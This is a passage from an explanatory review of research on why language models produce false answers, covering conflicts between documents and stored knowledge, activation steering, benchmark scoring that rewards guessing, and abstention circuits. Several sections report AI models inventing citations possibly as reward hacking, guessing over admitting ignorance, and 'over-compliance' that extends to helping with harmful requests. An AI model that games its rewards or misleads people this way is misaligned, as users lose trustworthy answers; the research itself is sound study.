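In another condition, the model first answered without any document. In the next message, it was told that a new source disagreed, given the false sentence and asked the question again. In a smaller test with 100 questions, the models were told to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

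| Model | Document alone | After giving its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

Claude's 99.1% partly reflects gaps in its knowledge, because it answered only 52% of the questions correctly without a document. But having answered correctly made little difference. In a version of the test that reminded Claude of its earlier answer within a single message, it followed the false sentence on 93.2% of the questions it had originally answered correctly and 95.4% of those it had got wrong.

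Fame made more difference once a model had given its own answer in a separate turn. Claude then followed the false sentence for 95.3% of the least-viewed subjects and 71.7% of the most-viewed. In the study's regression, ten times as many page views cut Claude's odds of following the document by about 59%. Bayes' theorem predicts this if frequent exposure in training leaves a firmer prior. Gemini hardly showed the effect, and DeepSeek's figure is low partly because it hedged, giving neither answer in about a quarter of cases.

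It is less clear why committing to an answer matters. Once the model has answered, its reply is part of the context, so it acts as evidence as well as reflecting the prior. That can't be the whole explanation, because the reply was in the context for both obscure and famous subjects. Being told that a new source disagreed may also have made the models more careful.

Instructions had the largest effect. When instructed to use only the document, the models followed its false sentences every time. When instructed to use its own knowledge, GPT-5.5 followed the same kind of false sentence 6.1% of the time. The weights were the same in both cases, so there is no single answer to how strong a model's prior is. The warning about errors was also evidence that the document might be unreliable, so it may have made the model rely less on the document rather than more on stored knowledge.

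### Why older studies disagreed

Earlier researchers had reached opposite conclusions about whether models favor their stored knowledge or the prompt when the two conflict. Models kept to the answer they learned in training about 47% of the time in a 2021 study by Longpre and colleagues, but followed the contradicting passage about 96% of the time in a 2024 study by Xie and colleagues.

*Three Regimes* traces the disagreement to how the researchers made the false passages. Longpre and colleagues replaced a name in a real passage and left the rest unchanged. If someone swaps the director's name in an article about *The Dark Knight*, the other details still point to Christopher Nolan. Xie and colleagues used fluent passages written to support the false answer. The paper reports a 49-point gap between the results, but it compares different measures, subtracting the 47% of cases where models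 kept their original answer in one study from the 96% where they adopted the false one in the other. Models in the first study adopted the false answer at most 53% of the time, so the true gap is at least 43 points.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, because all its false documents were single sentences. *Continuously Steering LLMs Sensitivity to Contextual Knowledge with Proxy Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that a false answer's plausibility matters. It used only questions that a model had answered correctly, and asked the model to choose between its own answer and a false one given in a passage. On one of the two quizzes, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 chose the passage's answer 65% of the time when the false answer was the same kind of thing as the true one, but only 20% of the time when it was a different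 kind of thing.

The amount of evidence in the prompt also matters. *Three Regimes* cites a 2022 study in which models given 50 to 100 passages fell back on a memorised answer less than 3.6% of the time.

### A knob inside the network

*Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (Minder, Du and colleagues, November 2024) describes a single direction in a network's internal activity that shifts a model between relying on its context and relying on its stored knowledge, without any change to the prompt.

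They first trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on prompts that combined a false statement, a question and an instruction either to ignore the context or to use only the context. Then they copied activity from a run with one instruction into a run with the other. Copying the output of the attention mechanism in layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer. Finally, they searched layer 16 for the one direction whose value made the difference. If $h$ is the list of numbers that the layer passes on and $u$ is a direction of length one, turning the knob means replacing $h$ with

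$$h' = h - (u \cdot h)\,u + c\,u$$

This replaces the network's value along $u$ with $c$. If the prompt names London as the capital of France, the model should answer "London" with $c = 6$ and "Paris" with $c = -6$.

When Minder and colleagues removed the instructions from the prompts and adjusted the direction instead, the model got both answers right for 83% of the test questions, compared with 95% with instructions and no adjustment. The same direction worked for 73% of questions in the ordinary chat version of the model, which had not been trained on this task. They found similar directions in two other model families, Gemma 2 and Mistral.

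In *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026) obtained such a direction more simply. They subtracted a model's average activity on questions with a false passage from its average activity on the same questions without one, then added multiples of the difference while the model ran. Answers shifted smoothly from one source to the other, with some mixed or hesitant replies in between. On one set of questions, the share of Gemma 2's answers drawn from stored knowledge rose from 32.8% to 80.9%, while the earlier knob method reached 58.6%. The same direction was also useful beyond contradicted facts, helping models use retrieved documents, long conversations and written rules.

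Wang and colleagues adjusted how much a large model relies on its context from outside the network. They trained one small model to follow its context and another to follow its stored knowledge, then added a multiple of the difference between their output scores to those of the large model. This roughly doubled the large Qwen 2.5 model's score for following documents. Context-aware decoding, which compares a model's own outputs with and without the document, helped Qwen but not the large Llama 3. Wang and colleagues think adding the document may change a large model's output too little to provide a useful signal.

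The knob resembles precision in that it is a single number that works in both directions and across many questions. But raising the precision of a prior should make the most difference where the prior is already firm. Doubling the prior's exponent turns odds of 9 to 1 into 81 to 1, but 3 to 2 into only 9 to 4. Lou and colleagues found the reverse in Llama 3.1. Steering towards stored knowledge raised the share of stored answers from 42.6% to 62.4% on easy questions and from 12.4% to 49.8% on hard ones. If the model knew less about the hard questions, the knob works more like a selector between stored knowledge and the prompt than like a multiplier on one of them.

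### Does anything turn the knob according to reliability?

Precision is useful because it can change with how reliable a signal is. A listener in a noisy room, for example, should automatically give less weight to what they hear. Minder and colleagues left for future work how a model could determine automatically when to rely on its context.

Models do respond to how a statement is presented. In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) gave models a false statement, such as that grass is purple, either as fact or as an unverified rumour. One version of Qwen 2.5 answered "purple" or another false colour 90% of the time when the statement was given as fact and 14% of the time when it was given as a rumour.

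To test whether the model itself uses a direction like the knob, the researchers found one that separated the two kinds of wording and swapped the model's natural values along it between matching prompts. They report that this reproduced 30% to 68% of the effect of wording, depending on the model. But their measure adds the effects of swapping each way, so a complete reversal would score 200%. An average swap therefore moved the model's choices about 15% to 34% of the way. Random directions had far less effect, so this direction is part of how the model chooses, though probably not most of it.

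The direction also worked poorly on other subjects. A direction learned from questions about colours scored 9% on questions about what objects are made of, compared with 57% for a direction learned from the materials questions themselves. This makes a general precision signal less likely, although Lou and colleagues' direction transferred well. The two results are compatible, because an engineer can push a model along a direction that the model hardly uses by itself.

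Source labels also affect models' answers. The 13 models in *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) favoured information from governments and newspapers over information from individuals and social media, but repeating the less credible source's information reversed the preference. A repeated statement from the same source adds little evidence, so a system that weighed evidence by reliability should not switch so easily.

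A harder test is whether models notice unreliable evidence that isn't labelled as unreliable. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), Pradhan and Goley showed six models a workplace conversation in which four sources gave different estimates. In one case, an analyst put customer retention at 49% while the others put it at about 82%. The analyst gave a 95% confidence interval of 48.97% to 49.03%, but with a sample of 2,400 the interval should be about 4 percentage points wide, not 0.06. Because precision is the inverse of variance, an interval 67 times too narrow overstates precision by a factor of more than 4,000.

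Adding impossible statistics to a description of a sound method increased the source's influence about 74% as much as adding valid ones did. A model that took the interval at face value would have given the analyst enormous weight, and one that checked it would have given the analyst less weight than if there had been no statistics. The models did neither, and they seem to have responded to the presence of statistics rather than their content.

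When the researchers showed the models only the analyst's message and asked for a statistical review, the models identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time, although they usually missed an equally impossible p-value in another scenario. In the four-source conversation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in its reasoning that "something seems off" about the interval but still moved its estimate most of the way to the analyst's.

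Telling the models to verify the statistics mostly reduced their reliance on valid and impossible statistics alike. Claude Opus 4.5 was a partial exception. On a scale from 0 (following the other sources) to 1 (following the analyst), the instruction lowered its reliance on the analyst by 0.24 when the statistics were impossible and by only 0.05 when they were valid.

### An exponent on common words

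The closest match to the precision of a prior concerns words, not facts. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, found a direction in the last step of the network that encodes how often each token occurs in ordinary text. They used it to split a model's probabilities into two parts:

$$p(w \mid \text{context}) \propto p_{\text{frequency}}(w)^{\lambda}\,L(w)$$

Here $p_{\text{frequency}}(w)$ is how common the token $w$ is, and $L(w)$ is the contribution of the context. The exponent $\lambda$ plays the same role as the weight of the prior in a choice between stored knowledge and a document. $\lambda$ was high at the start of a passage and fell as the passage became more informative. Splicing in a different article halfway through made it jump and then fall again, while shuffling the words kept it high.

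Part of the fall is probably automatic, although it looks like a prior whose weight adjusts to circumstances. A good prediction after "In the Louvre, we can find the" will favour unusual words, so it will resemble ordinary word frequencies less, whatever process produced it. Informative evidence can also outweigh the prior in Bayes' theorem without any change in the prior's exponent.

Changing $\lambda$ directly is more informative. The researchers multiplied it by 0.65 while a small Llama model worked on 1,536 school maths problems, and errors fell by 14.3%, which would raise accuracy from 87.7% to about 89.5%. Raising $\lambda$ made the model perform worse. In one problem, the model divided cookies among four friends but left out the party's host. It had given a probability of 16% to "invited", a word that would have led it to count the host, but a comma was more probable. With a smaller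 $\lambda$, "invited" became the most probable option and the model answered correctly.

Weakening a prior prevented an error here because the prompt contained the necessary information. The effect may not be general. In a wider test, all nine models improved at their best setting, but only two of the improvements were statistically significant, and picking the best of several settings will usually produce some apparent gain.

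### When stored knowledge overrides the evidence

Some researchers explain false answers as the result of too much reliance on priors, which is close to the strong-priors account of hallucination and the opposite of a relaxed-priors reading. Bhatt (2026), in *Predictive Coding and Information Bottleneck for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, built a detector on this idea. Its main measure, called uptake, is how much a document changes the probabilities of the answer:

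$$U = D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(A \mid Q, C)\,\|\,P(A \mid Q)\big)$$

$Q$ is the question, $C$ the document and $A$ the answer, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. In practice, Bhatt takes the logarithm of the answer's probability with the document and subtracts the logarithm of its probability without it. The difference is 4.5 if the document raises the probability from 1% to 90%, but only 0.02 if the rise is from 90% to 92%. The detector treats an answer with a smaller difference as more likely to be false.

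Uptake helped to separate false answers from true ones when combined with other measures, such as whether the model still agrees with its answer after rephrasing. Given one of each, the combined detector ranked the false answer as more suspicious about 80% of the time, and about 87% after further training and added measures. This supports the idea that some errors come from ignoring the document, but the test used only 200 examples, all from a benchmark for answers based on documents. Uptake can also be misleading, because it is low when a model already knew the right answer and high when a model copies a falsehood from the document.

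Experiments on small networks show how such overreliance can develop. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Hallucinations Arise?*, trained networks on routes through a map of ten points. Each prompt listed some of the links on the map, and the network had to find a route using only those. Early in training, it often used links that were on the full map but missing from the prompt. The researchers call this *path reuse*. With 20% of the possible training examples, the network eventually learned to use only the links in the prompt. With 0.1%, the errors persisted no matter how long training lasted.

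The network therefore learned its general map before it learned to let the prompt restrict that map. In larger maps, networks that trained for too long also made a different kind of error. They began to skip intermediate points and invent direct links, even without a contradicting prompt. Here the stored knowledge itself is faulty, so changing the relative weight of prompt and memory would not repair it. Both results come from networks trained from scratch on artificial material, so they show what can happen in this kind of network but not how often it happens in a commercial chatbot.

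Image-and-text models can make a similar error, known as object hallucination. Shown a fork on a table, a model may also describe a knife, because the two often appear together in its training data. If this association favours a knife by 4 to 1 and a blurred picture favours no knife by 2 to 1, the combined odds still favour a knife by 2 to 1. This error is closer to a human hallucination than an invented book title is, because the model misreports what is in the picture. But the expectation need not be too strong, since poor image processing can also produce the error. If better processing made the picture favour no knife by 10 to 1, the same expectation would leave the odds at 2.5 to 1 against a knife.

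### When the document overrides what the model knows

The opposite failure can occur in the same model. In *Task Matters* (2025), Sun, Bai and Dredze first established each model's stored answer to a question by asking it in several ways. One such answer might be that debris from an asteroid impact caused the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. The researchers then gave the model a passage that matched its answer, a plausible one that attributed the grooves to the gravity of Mars, or an absurd one that attributed them to a dance party.

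When told to use only the passage, GPT-5.2 was about 31 points less accurate with an absurd passage than with one that agreed with its stored knowledge, so that knowledge was still interfering. When told to use only its own knowledge, it was 89.2% accurate with an agreeing passage, 71.8% with an absurd one and 33.7% with a plausible contradiction. The model therefore relied too much on its stored knowledge under the first instruction and too little under the second.

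GPT-5.2's fall to 33.7% seems to conflict with the result for GPT-5.5, which strongly resisted false sentences when told to use its own knowledge. But both the models and the material differ. Sun and colleagues used realistic passages about questions with more than one acceptable answer, and a good passage supporting a defensible alternative is harder to dismiss than a bare sentence with a random name in it.

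A false assumption in a question can have the same effect as a false document. The models Jung and Gonen tested were more likely to accept an invented term when the question presupposed that it existed. The models could often judge correctly when asked whether the thing existed, but the wording of the other questions acted as evidence and overrode that judgment.

Both kinds of error are therefore real, and some experiments reveal a problem with the evidence instead of the prior:

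| Experiment | Error | Weight of stored knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| False sentence before a question | Abandons a known fact | Too little |
| GPT-5.2, told to use only the passage | Keeps to its stored answer | Too much |
| GPT-5.2, told to use only its own knowledge | Adopts the passage's answer | Too little |
| Question about an invented term | Accepts that the thing exists | Too little |
| Answers with low uptake | Ignores the document | Too much |
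| Path reuse | Uses memorised links that the prompt leaves out | Too much |
| Absent object in a picture | Describes what usually appears | Too much, unless the picture counts for too little |
| Maths problems with a lower $\lambda$ | A common word displaces the right one | Too much, but only for word frequency |
| Impossible statistics | Trusts an unreliable source | Not tested, since the conflict is between sources |

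No fixed weighting of the document against stored knowledge can prevent both the errors from following a wrong document and the errors from following a wrong stored answer. Suppose documents are right 80% of the time, stored answers are right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. A model that always follows the document is wrong 20% of the time, and one that always follows its stored knowledge is wrong 30% of the time. A model that could tell which source was right would fail only when both were wrong, or 6% of the time. Most of the possible improvement comes from judging reliability, which models did badly with the impossible statistics.

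The errors that best fit a relaxed prior also have support in the prompt, so they aren't unsupported answers in the strict sense. For example, a model may name the wrong director because its prompt, which is false, named that director. When nobody supplies a document and the model has no reliable stored knowledge, as with the poet's birth month, it doesn't have two sources to weigh against each other.

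## Why language models answer when they do not know

A chatbot that doesn't know an obscure poet's birth month could say "I don't know", but it often invents one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues give the best-known explanation in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Nature, 2026). They argue that learning to predict text makes some false statements unavoidable, and that developers then judge models by tests that reward guessing. Three of the paper's four authors have worked for OpenAI. Their explanation does not involve a weakened prior.

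### False statements from true text

Errors in the training text can lead to false answers, but Kalai and colleagues prove that a model would make some false statements even if all of its training text were true. Their proof links writing statements to judging whether a statement is valid, which looks like an easier task.

Imagine a test in which half the statements come from the same source as the training text, and the other half are plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test, because it gives every statement a probability. If there are $|E|$ plausible errors, a statement passes as valid when the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. Theorem 1 then says that

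$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's own statements that are false, $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ (for "is it valid") is the share of test statements it misjudges, and $|V|$ is the number of valid statements. The last term, $\delta$, measures one kind of calibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements that pass and how often those statements occur in the training source. Training a model to predict text tends to make $\delta$ small.

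The 2 comes from considering the two possible misjudgments:

1. If a false statement passes, the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. Its share of the test is only half of $1/|E|$, so it is at least twice as common in the model's output as in the test.
2. If true statements fail, they are twice as common in the training source as in the test, because true statements fill only half the test. A calibrated model writes improbable statements about as often as they occur in the source. Few of those it writes can be true, since there are only $|V|$ true statements and each that fails has a probability of at most $1/|E|$. The rest must be false.

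A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so the ratio of valid answers to wrong ones, $|V|/|E|$, is about 0.5%. A perfectly calibrated model that got 10% of the test wrong would therefore make false statements at least 19.5% of the time.

Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays don't, so a model can't work out a birthday that is missing from its training data. By a further theorem, the rate of false answers about such facts before post-training should be at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should give false answers about at least roughly 20% of birthdays.

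The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated how much a sample had missed from the number of things that appeared in it only once. If a fifth of the birthdays in a huge body of text appear only once, about a fifth of the birthdays in the next batch of text will be new. A model that has learned how often people state birthdays will state them just as often, including for people whose birthdays were not in its training text. Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) contained an earlier version of this result, which did not include prompts or the option of saying "I don't know".

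The 20% is an approximation for very large bodies of text. The full formula for birthdays is

$$\text{err} \ge s - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $s$ is the share of facts that appear once and $N$ is the number of training examples. With $s$ at 20% and perfect calibration, a million examples guarantee a false-answer rate of only about 8%, and a hundred million guarantee about 18%.

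Kalai and colleagues' birthday theorem fits the general pattern that models invent more about rare things. Jung and Gonen found that models also treat non-existent terms much as they treat rare ones. But the theorem doesn't explain invented references very well, and these are the best-known kind of unsupported answer. Authors and publishers advertise their work, so most titles appear many times, yet models still make titles up. Kalai and colleagues concede this and suggest, perhaps rightly, that a neural network is a poor way to store a list of publications.

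It also applies only to a model whose output still matches the frequencies in its training text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025 preprint) points out that a system with a database and a calculator could answer a fixed set of questions and otherwise say "I don't know". It would make no false statements but would be very badly calibrated as measured by $\delta$. False answers are therefore avoidable in principle, and post-training is the obvious place to remove them.

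### How tests reward guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A model that guesses a birthday at random has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while one that abstains has none, so guessing produces a higher score over thousands of questions. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, might still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer with factual errors.

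A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs $L$ points, and "I don't know" earns 0. If the probability of being right is $p$, the expected score from answering is

$$p - L(1-p)$$

This is above zero when

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L} = t$$

With a penalty of 3, the threshold $t$ is 3/4, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 75%. (The preprint gives this penalty as 2, which is a misprint.) At 80% the expected gain is 0.2 points, and at 60% the expected loss is 0.6. With no penalty, the threshold is zero and any guess is worth making.

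To see how scoring affects developers' choices, Kalai and colleagues tested four models in February 2026 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They then added a check in which each model answered twice and judged whether its answers agreed. If they did not, the system responded "I don't know". The rates of false answers below can be calculated from the published scores because, with a penalty of 1 for each false answer, the score is the share of correct answers minus the share of false ones.

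| Model | Correct | False | No answer | Correct with check | False with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed between a third and two-thirds of the false answers, but it also removed some correct ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the prompt, the systems with a check scored higher at every penalty above zero. They also scored higher at zero, but there the researchers had replaced the check with a step in which the model picked the better of its two answers, so the check does not explain that gain.

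Newer models have since replaced all four, but a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, gave a more revealing result. When the prompt didn't mention scoring, it answered 16.0% of the questions correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and gave no answer to the rest. When the prompt said that only correct answers would earn credit and told it to make its best guess, incorrect answers rose to 76.7% and correct ones to 21.8%. Only about 9% of the additional answers were correct, so GPT-5-mini had mostly been right to withhold them. Its weights were the same in both cases, so the change in the prompt caused the increase in false answers, and there is no sign that it loosened what the model knew.

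Models differ widely in how often they abstain. Of the questions it did not get right, GPT-5 answered 86% falsely, compared with 48% for Claude Opus 4.5. For models from spring 2026, the website Live in the Future reports rates from another test, AA-Omniscience, of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly, so if its 86% refers only to the questions it did not get right, it answered about 37% of all questions falsely. The site instead concludes that the model gave about three false answers for every two correct ones, which can't be right because 86% false and 57% correct add up to 143%. Comparable rates for models from late 2026 are hard to find.

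Some models hardly ever decline to answer. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) tested whether models recognise particular names. One group of models often replied "unknown", especially for obscure names, while another group produced a confident biography every time.

### Does a model choose to guess?

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) objects that describing language models as guessing assumes they could leave a question blank, as a student can. On this view, a model only ever computes the next token, so rewards can change the style of its output but cannot stop it from generating.

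This is right about the mechanism, and it is a useful warning against picturing a model that weighs its chances like a student in an exam. But "I don't know" is also a string of tokens, and training can make it more probable. GPT-5-mini answered most of the SimpleQA questions this way. The difference between 21% and 77% false answers is far too large to be a matter of style. The argument about incentives also holds even if models don't want points. If guessing raises scores and developers keep the versions that score highest, they will tend to keep versions that guess.

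*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested whether rewards have made models invent more, using 900 questions about American court cases, scientific papers and medical research. A third concerned well-known works, a third obscure ones, and a third works that do not exist. The 12 models included *base models*, which have had no post-training, and later versions of the same models. Invented citations rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after post-training. The low figure for base models does not contradict the birthday theorem, which sets no minimum for a model that seldom offers a citation.

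In another experiment, Naboulsi changed only the prompt given to each model. Asking for citations made post-trained models invent far more of them, but did not have this effect on the three original base models. The difference between the two groups was 47.8 percentage points. Asking for a longer answer had a smaller effect, so length alone does not explain the increase.

Naboulsi had also predicted, before collecting any data, that post-training would raise invention most where the temptation was greatest, but it did not. The results could also have a simpler cause, since post-training teaches models to follow instructions, and a model asked for sources supplies things that look like sources. Naboulsi's verdict on whether fake citations are a way of gaming rewards is "possibly, but not proven". Proving it would require changing the reward during training and checking whether the rate of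 invention changed too.

### An objection that comes too late

If post-training encourages answers, a model might show internal signs of a conflict between answering and abstaining. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) looked for these signs in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Half the questions had no supported answer, either because nobody knows the answer or because the accompanying text lacked the necessary information.

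From a model's scores for its first token, Nguyen and colleagues took the highest among tokens that begin an answer and subtracted the highest among tokens that begin a phrase such as "I don't know":

$$\Delta = z_{\text{answer}} - z_{\text{abstain}}$$

If $\Delta$ is positive, the model leans towards answering. One version of Qwen 3.5 had a $\Delta$ of 3.25 on a question with no answer. At a temperature of 1, this makes the best answering token about 26 times as probable as the best abstaining one. In 97.6% of cases, the sign of $\Delta$ matched whether the models then answered or abstained.

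On average, $\Delta$ was lower for unanswerable questions. When one question of each kind was compared, $\Delta$ was lower for the unanswerable one about 81% of the time. Even so, it favoured answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, from 11% in the best model to 41% in the worst. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that models answer despite carrying signs that they should not.

The averages do not quite establish this, because the signs could be missing for exactly those 27%. The researchers found better evidence by training a small separate program to read parts of the network. Its judgments of whether a question was answerable were correct 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for judgments based on the sign of $\Delta$. The models therefore contained useful information that their answers did not fully reflect.

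To find the components involved, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to each attention head and each of the other main processing blocks. They trained the gates to separate answerable from unanswerable questions, while pushing all of them first towards open and then towards closed. The components that mattered, whose gates resisted the push, made up between 2.0% and 11.8% of the total, with a median of 5.2%. Those that promoted answering tended to be in earlier layers, while those that promoted abstaining were mostly in the last fifth of the network and were often too weak to reverse the tendency to answer.

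This looks like the failed check in patients who confabulate, though a model may never have had a check that worked. Switching off the parts that promote abstaining made models answer more, as expected, but so did switching off the parts that promote answering, which complicates the account. In the second case, 31.7% of decisions flipped from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% flipped the other way. Nguyen and colleagues explain that these second parts also help to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones, so "promotes answering" is at best a partial description. They did not study wrong answers to questions that do have an answer, such as when a real person's birthday is.

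### When a name is familiar

In an earlier account of why models invent answers, the default is instead to decline. In Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, the format of a conversation with an assistant activates features (patterns of internal activity with a recognisable meaning) that represent being unable to answer. When the question mentions something well known, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, other features suppress this default and the model answers. By adjusting these features, researchers could make the model invent answers to questions it would normally decline, or decline questions it would normally answer correctly.

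The mechanism fails when the model recognises a name but lacks the requested fact. If a user asks for a paper by a particular researcher, the model can recognise the name, suppress its default refusal and then invent a title because it has none to recall. Some evidence suggests that a real error arose this way. Recognising a name is normally a reasonable sign that more information is available, just as a person who recognises an author might expect to remember one of their books.

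*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) says this account treats a false answer as a failure of suppression, and reports a result that fits it. Among 32,768 features, the study found several connected with refusing, including one that helps produce the first word of a refusal, but no equivalent for invention. The features most closely linked to wrong answers concerned the topic and the phrasing. If invention is what happens when nothing prevents an answer, it needs no feature of its own. However, the researchers extracted the features from the base model and applied them to its post-trained version, so they could have missed a feature that post-training created.

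Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to refuse by default unless it recognizes what it is being asked about, whereas the models that Nguyen and colleagues studied lean towards answering by default. Both accounts may be right, since they concern different models and different questions. For instance, a question about the distant future may contain only familiar words.

### Neurons that go with false answers

*H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) looked for individual neurons whose activity predicts a false answer. The researchers recorded neuron activity in six models as the models answered trivia questions, then trained a simple classifier to use as few neurons as possible. It needed fewer than one in a thousand. With the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, it identified false answers to new trivia questions with 78.4% accuracy, compared with 61.7% for a classifier using the same number of random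 neurons. It also worked on questions about invented things in five of the six models, but with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 it did worse than the random-neuron classifier.

The researchers then raised and lowered the activity of these neurons. Raising it made models more likely to accept a false premise, such as that cats have feathers, or the claims in a misleading document. It also made them more likely to drop a correct answer when the user doubted it, and to help with harmful requests. Gao and colleagues interpret this as *over-compliance*, a tendency to give users what they seem to want at the expense of truth or safety. The neurons also predicted false answers in the base models, before any post-training, so post-training may strengthen a tendency that was already there.

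Later tests weaken the idea that these neurons are the source of false answers. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that errors can be predicted from a few neurons. But 19 of the 22 it found in Google's Gemma 3 closely tracked the activity of other neurons, so the classifier could have used others about as well. Switching off nine of them lowered accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%, while switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. The effect is small, and accuracy would be expected to rise if these neurons caused errors. Some of the drop may have come from the model declining to answer more often, since the researchers counted refusals as wrong.

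Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested the method on six subjects, including law, finance and computer code. Given a false answer and a true one, a classifier trained on the same subject ranked them correctly 78.3% of the time. A classifier trained on a different subject did so 56.3% of the time, not far above chance. A single cause, whether a relaxed prior or over-compliance, should leave similar traces in the network whatever the subject, so this result counts against there being one.

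### Calibration before and after post-training

GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before its reinforcement learning, according to an OpenAI graph reproduced in the preprint. When it gave an option a probability of about 70%, that option was right about 70% of the time. After reinforcement learning, its probabilities matched its accuracy less closely. In a talk with the same title as the preprint, Vempala (2025) says that post-training reduced both false answers and calibration.

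A loss of calibration in the sense of $\delta$ can be a good sign. A base model whose training data lacks a poet's birthday is perfectly calibrated if it spreads its probability evenly over the dates, but it will then give a false date almost every time. To abstain, it has to lose some of that calibration by moving probability to "I don't know", which people write far less often than models should.

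Losing calibration is harmful when a model answers more confidently than its accuracy justifies. In a test by Kalai and colleagues, four models were told that they would lose 3 points for each wrong answer, so they should have answered only when they were more than 75% likely to be right. All four scored below the zero they would have got by never answering, which means that fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were correct.

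Language models' stated confidence can be wrong too. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, also measures how confident models are in their answers. In mid-2025, most models' stated confidence differed from their accuracy by more than 70 percentage points. Since every model got less than 30% of the questions right, the gap must have come almost entirely from overconfidence.

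A relaxed prior should instead make a model underconfident. In the earlier example, halving the exponent on stored knowledge lowered the probability of the leading answer from 0.90 to 0.75. If the model was calibrated beforehand, such answers are still right 90% of the time, but the model now gives them a probability of only 0.75.

### Answers that change and answers that don't

When a model has no information, its answers should vary. The preprint describes asking DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and telling it to reply only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong. In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues published a method called *semantic entropy* for detecting such errors. It samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and measures how evenly the answers are spread over the groups. Ten different dates have an entropy of 3.3 bits, while ten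 versions of "14 March" have an entropy of zero.

The method misses errors that a model repeats. Kalai and colleagues used a simple version of the same idea, in which an answer passed only if the model's two attempts agreed. About a third of the false answers from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4 passed, as did about two-thirds of those from Claude Opus 4.5. Two random guesses at a birthday would match only once in 365 times, so many of these errors must come from a strong tendency to give a particular wrong answer, perhaps because the model learned a mistake or confused two similar people.

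In Nguyen and colleagues' comparison, semantic entropy ranked an answerable and an unanswerable question correctly only about 53% of the time, averaged over the ten models. This is weak evidence about repeated errors, because a model that correctly says "I don't know" ten times also has an entropy of zero.

A relaxed prior could explain the answers that vary, but so could the model having no knowledge to relax, just as well. Repeated errors are much harder to explain this way, because relaxing a prior should make answers vary more.

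### Could the weakened prior be a prior for abstaining?

The best evidence for something like a relaxed prior comes from Gao and colleagues. Increasing the activity of the neurons they studied made models more likely to accept false claims in a misleading document, as expected if stored knowledge loses weight. But it also made the models help with harmful requests, which has nothing to do with how much weight they give to stored knowledge. A tendency to comply too readily with whatever is in the prompt explains both effects.

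A defender of the comparison could say that the relevant prior is the model's expectation that it cannot answer, not a belief about facts. Claude 3.5 Haiku's default refusal behaves somewhat like such a prior. Suppose it favours abstaining by 4 to 1, and a familiar name favours answering by 3 to 1. The model still leans towards abstaining, by 4 to 3. Halving the exponent on the prior turns the 4 into a 2, so the weaker prior leads the model to favour answering by 3 to 2 and invent a title.

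This is the most promising way to apply the relaxed-priors account to unsupported answers, and it can be tested. If the only problem is that the expectation has too little weight, giving it more should fix the errors. Nguyen and colleagues did something similar by amplifying the parts of the network that promote abstaining. The figures below are averages over their ten models. The 25% follows from the separate program's overall accuracy, given equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions.

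| Change | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Parts that promote abstaining amplified | 19.7% | 41.5% |
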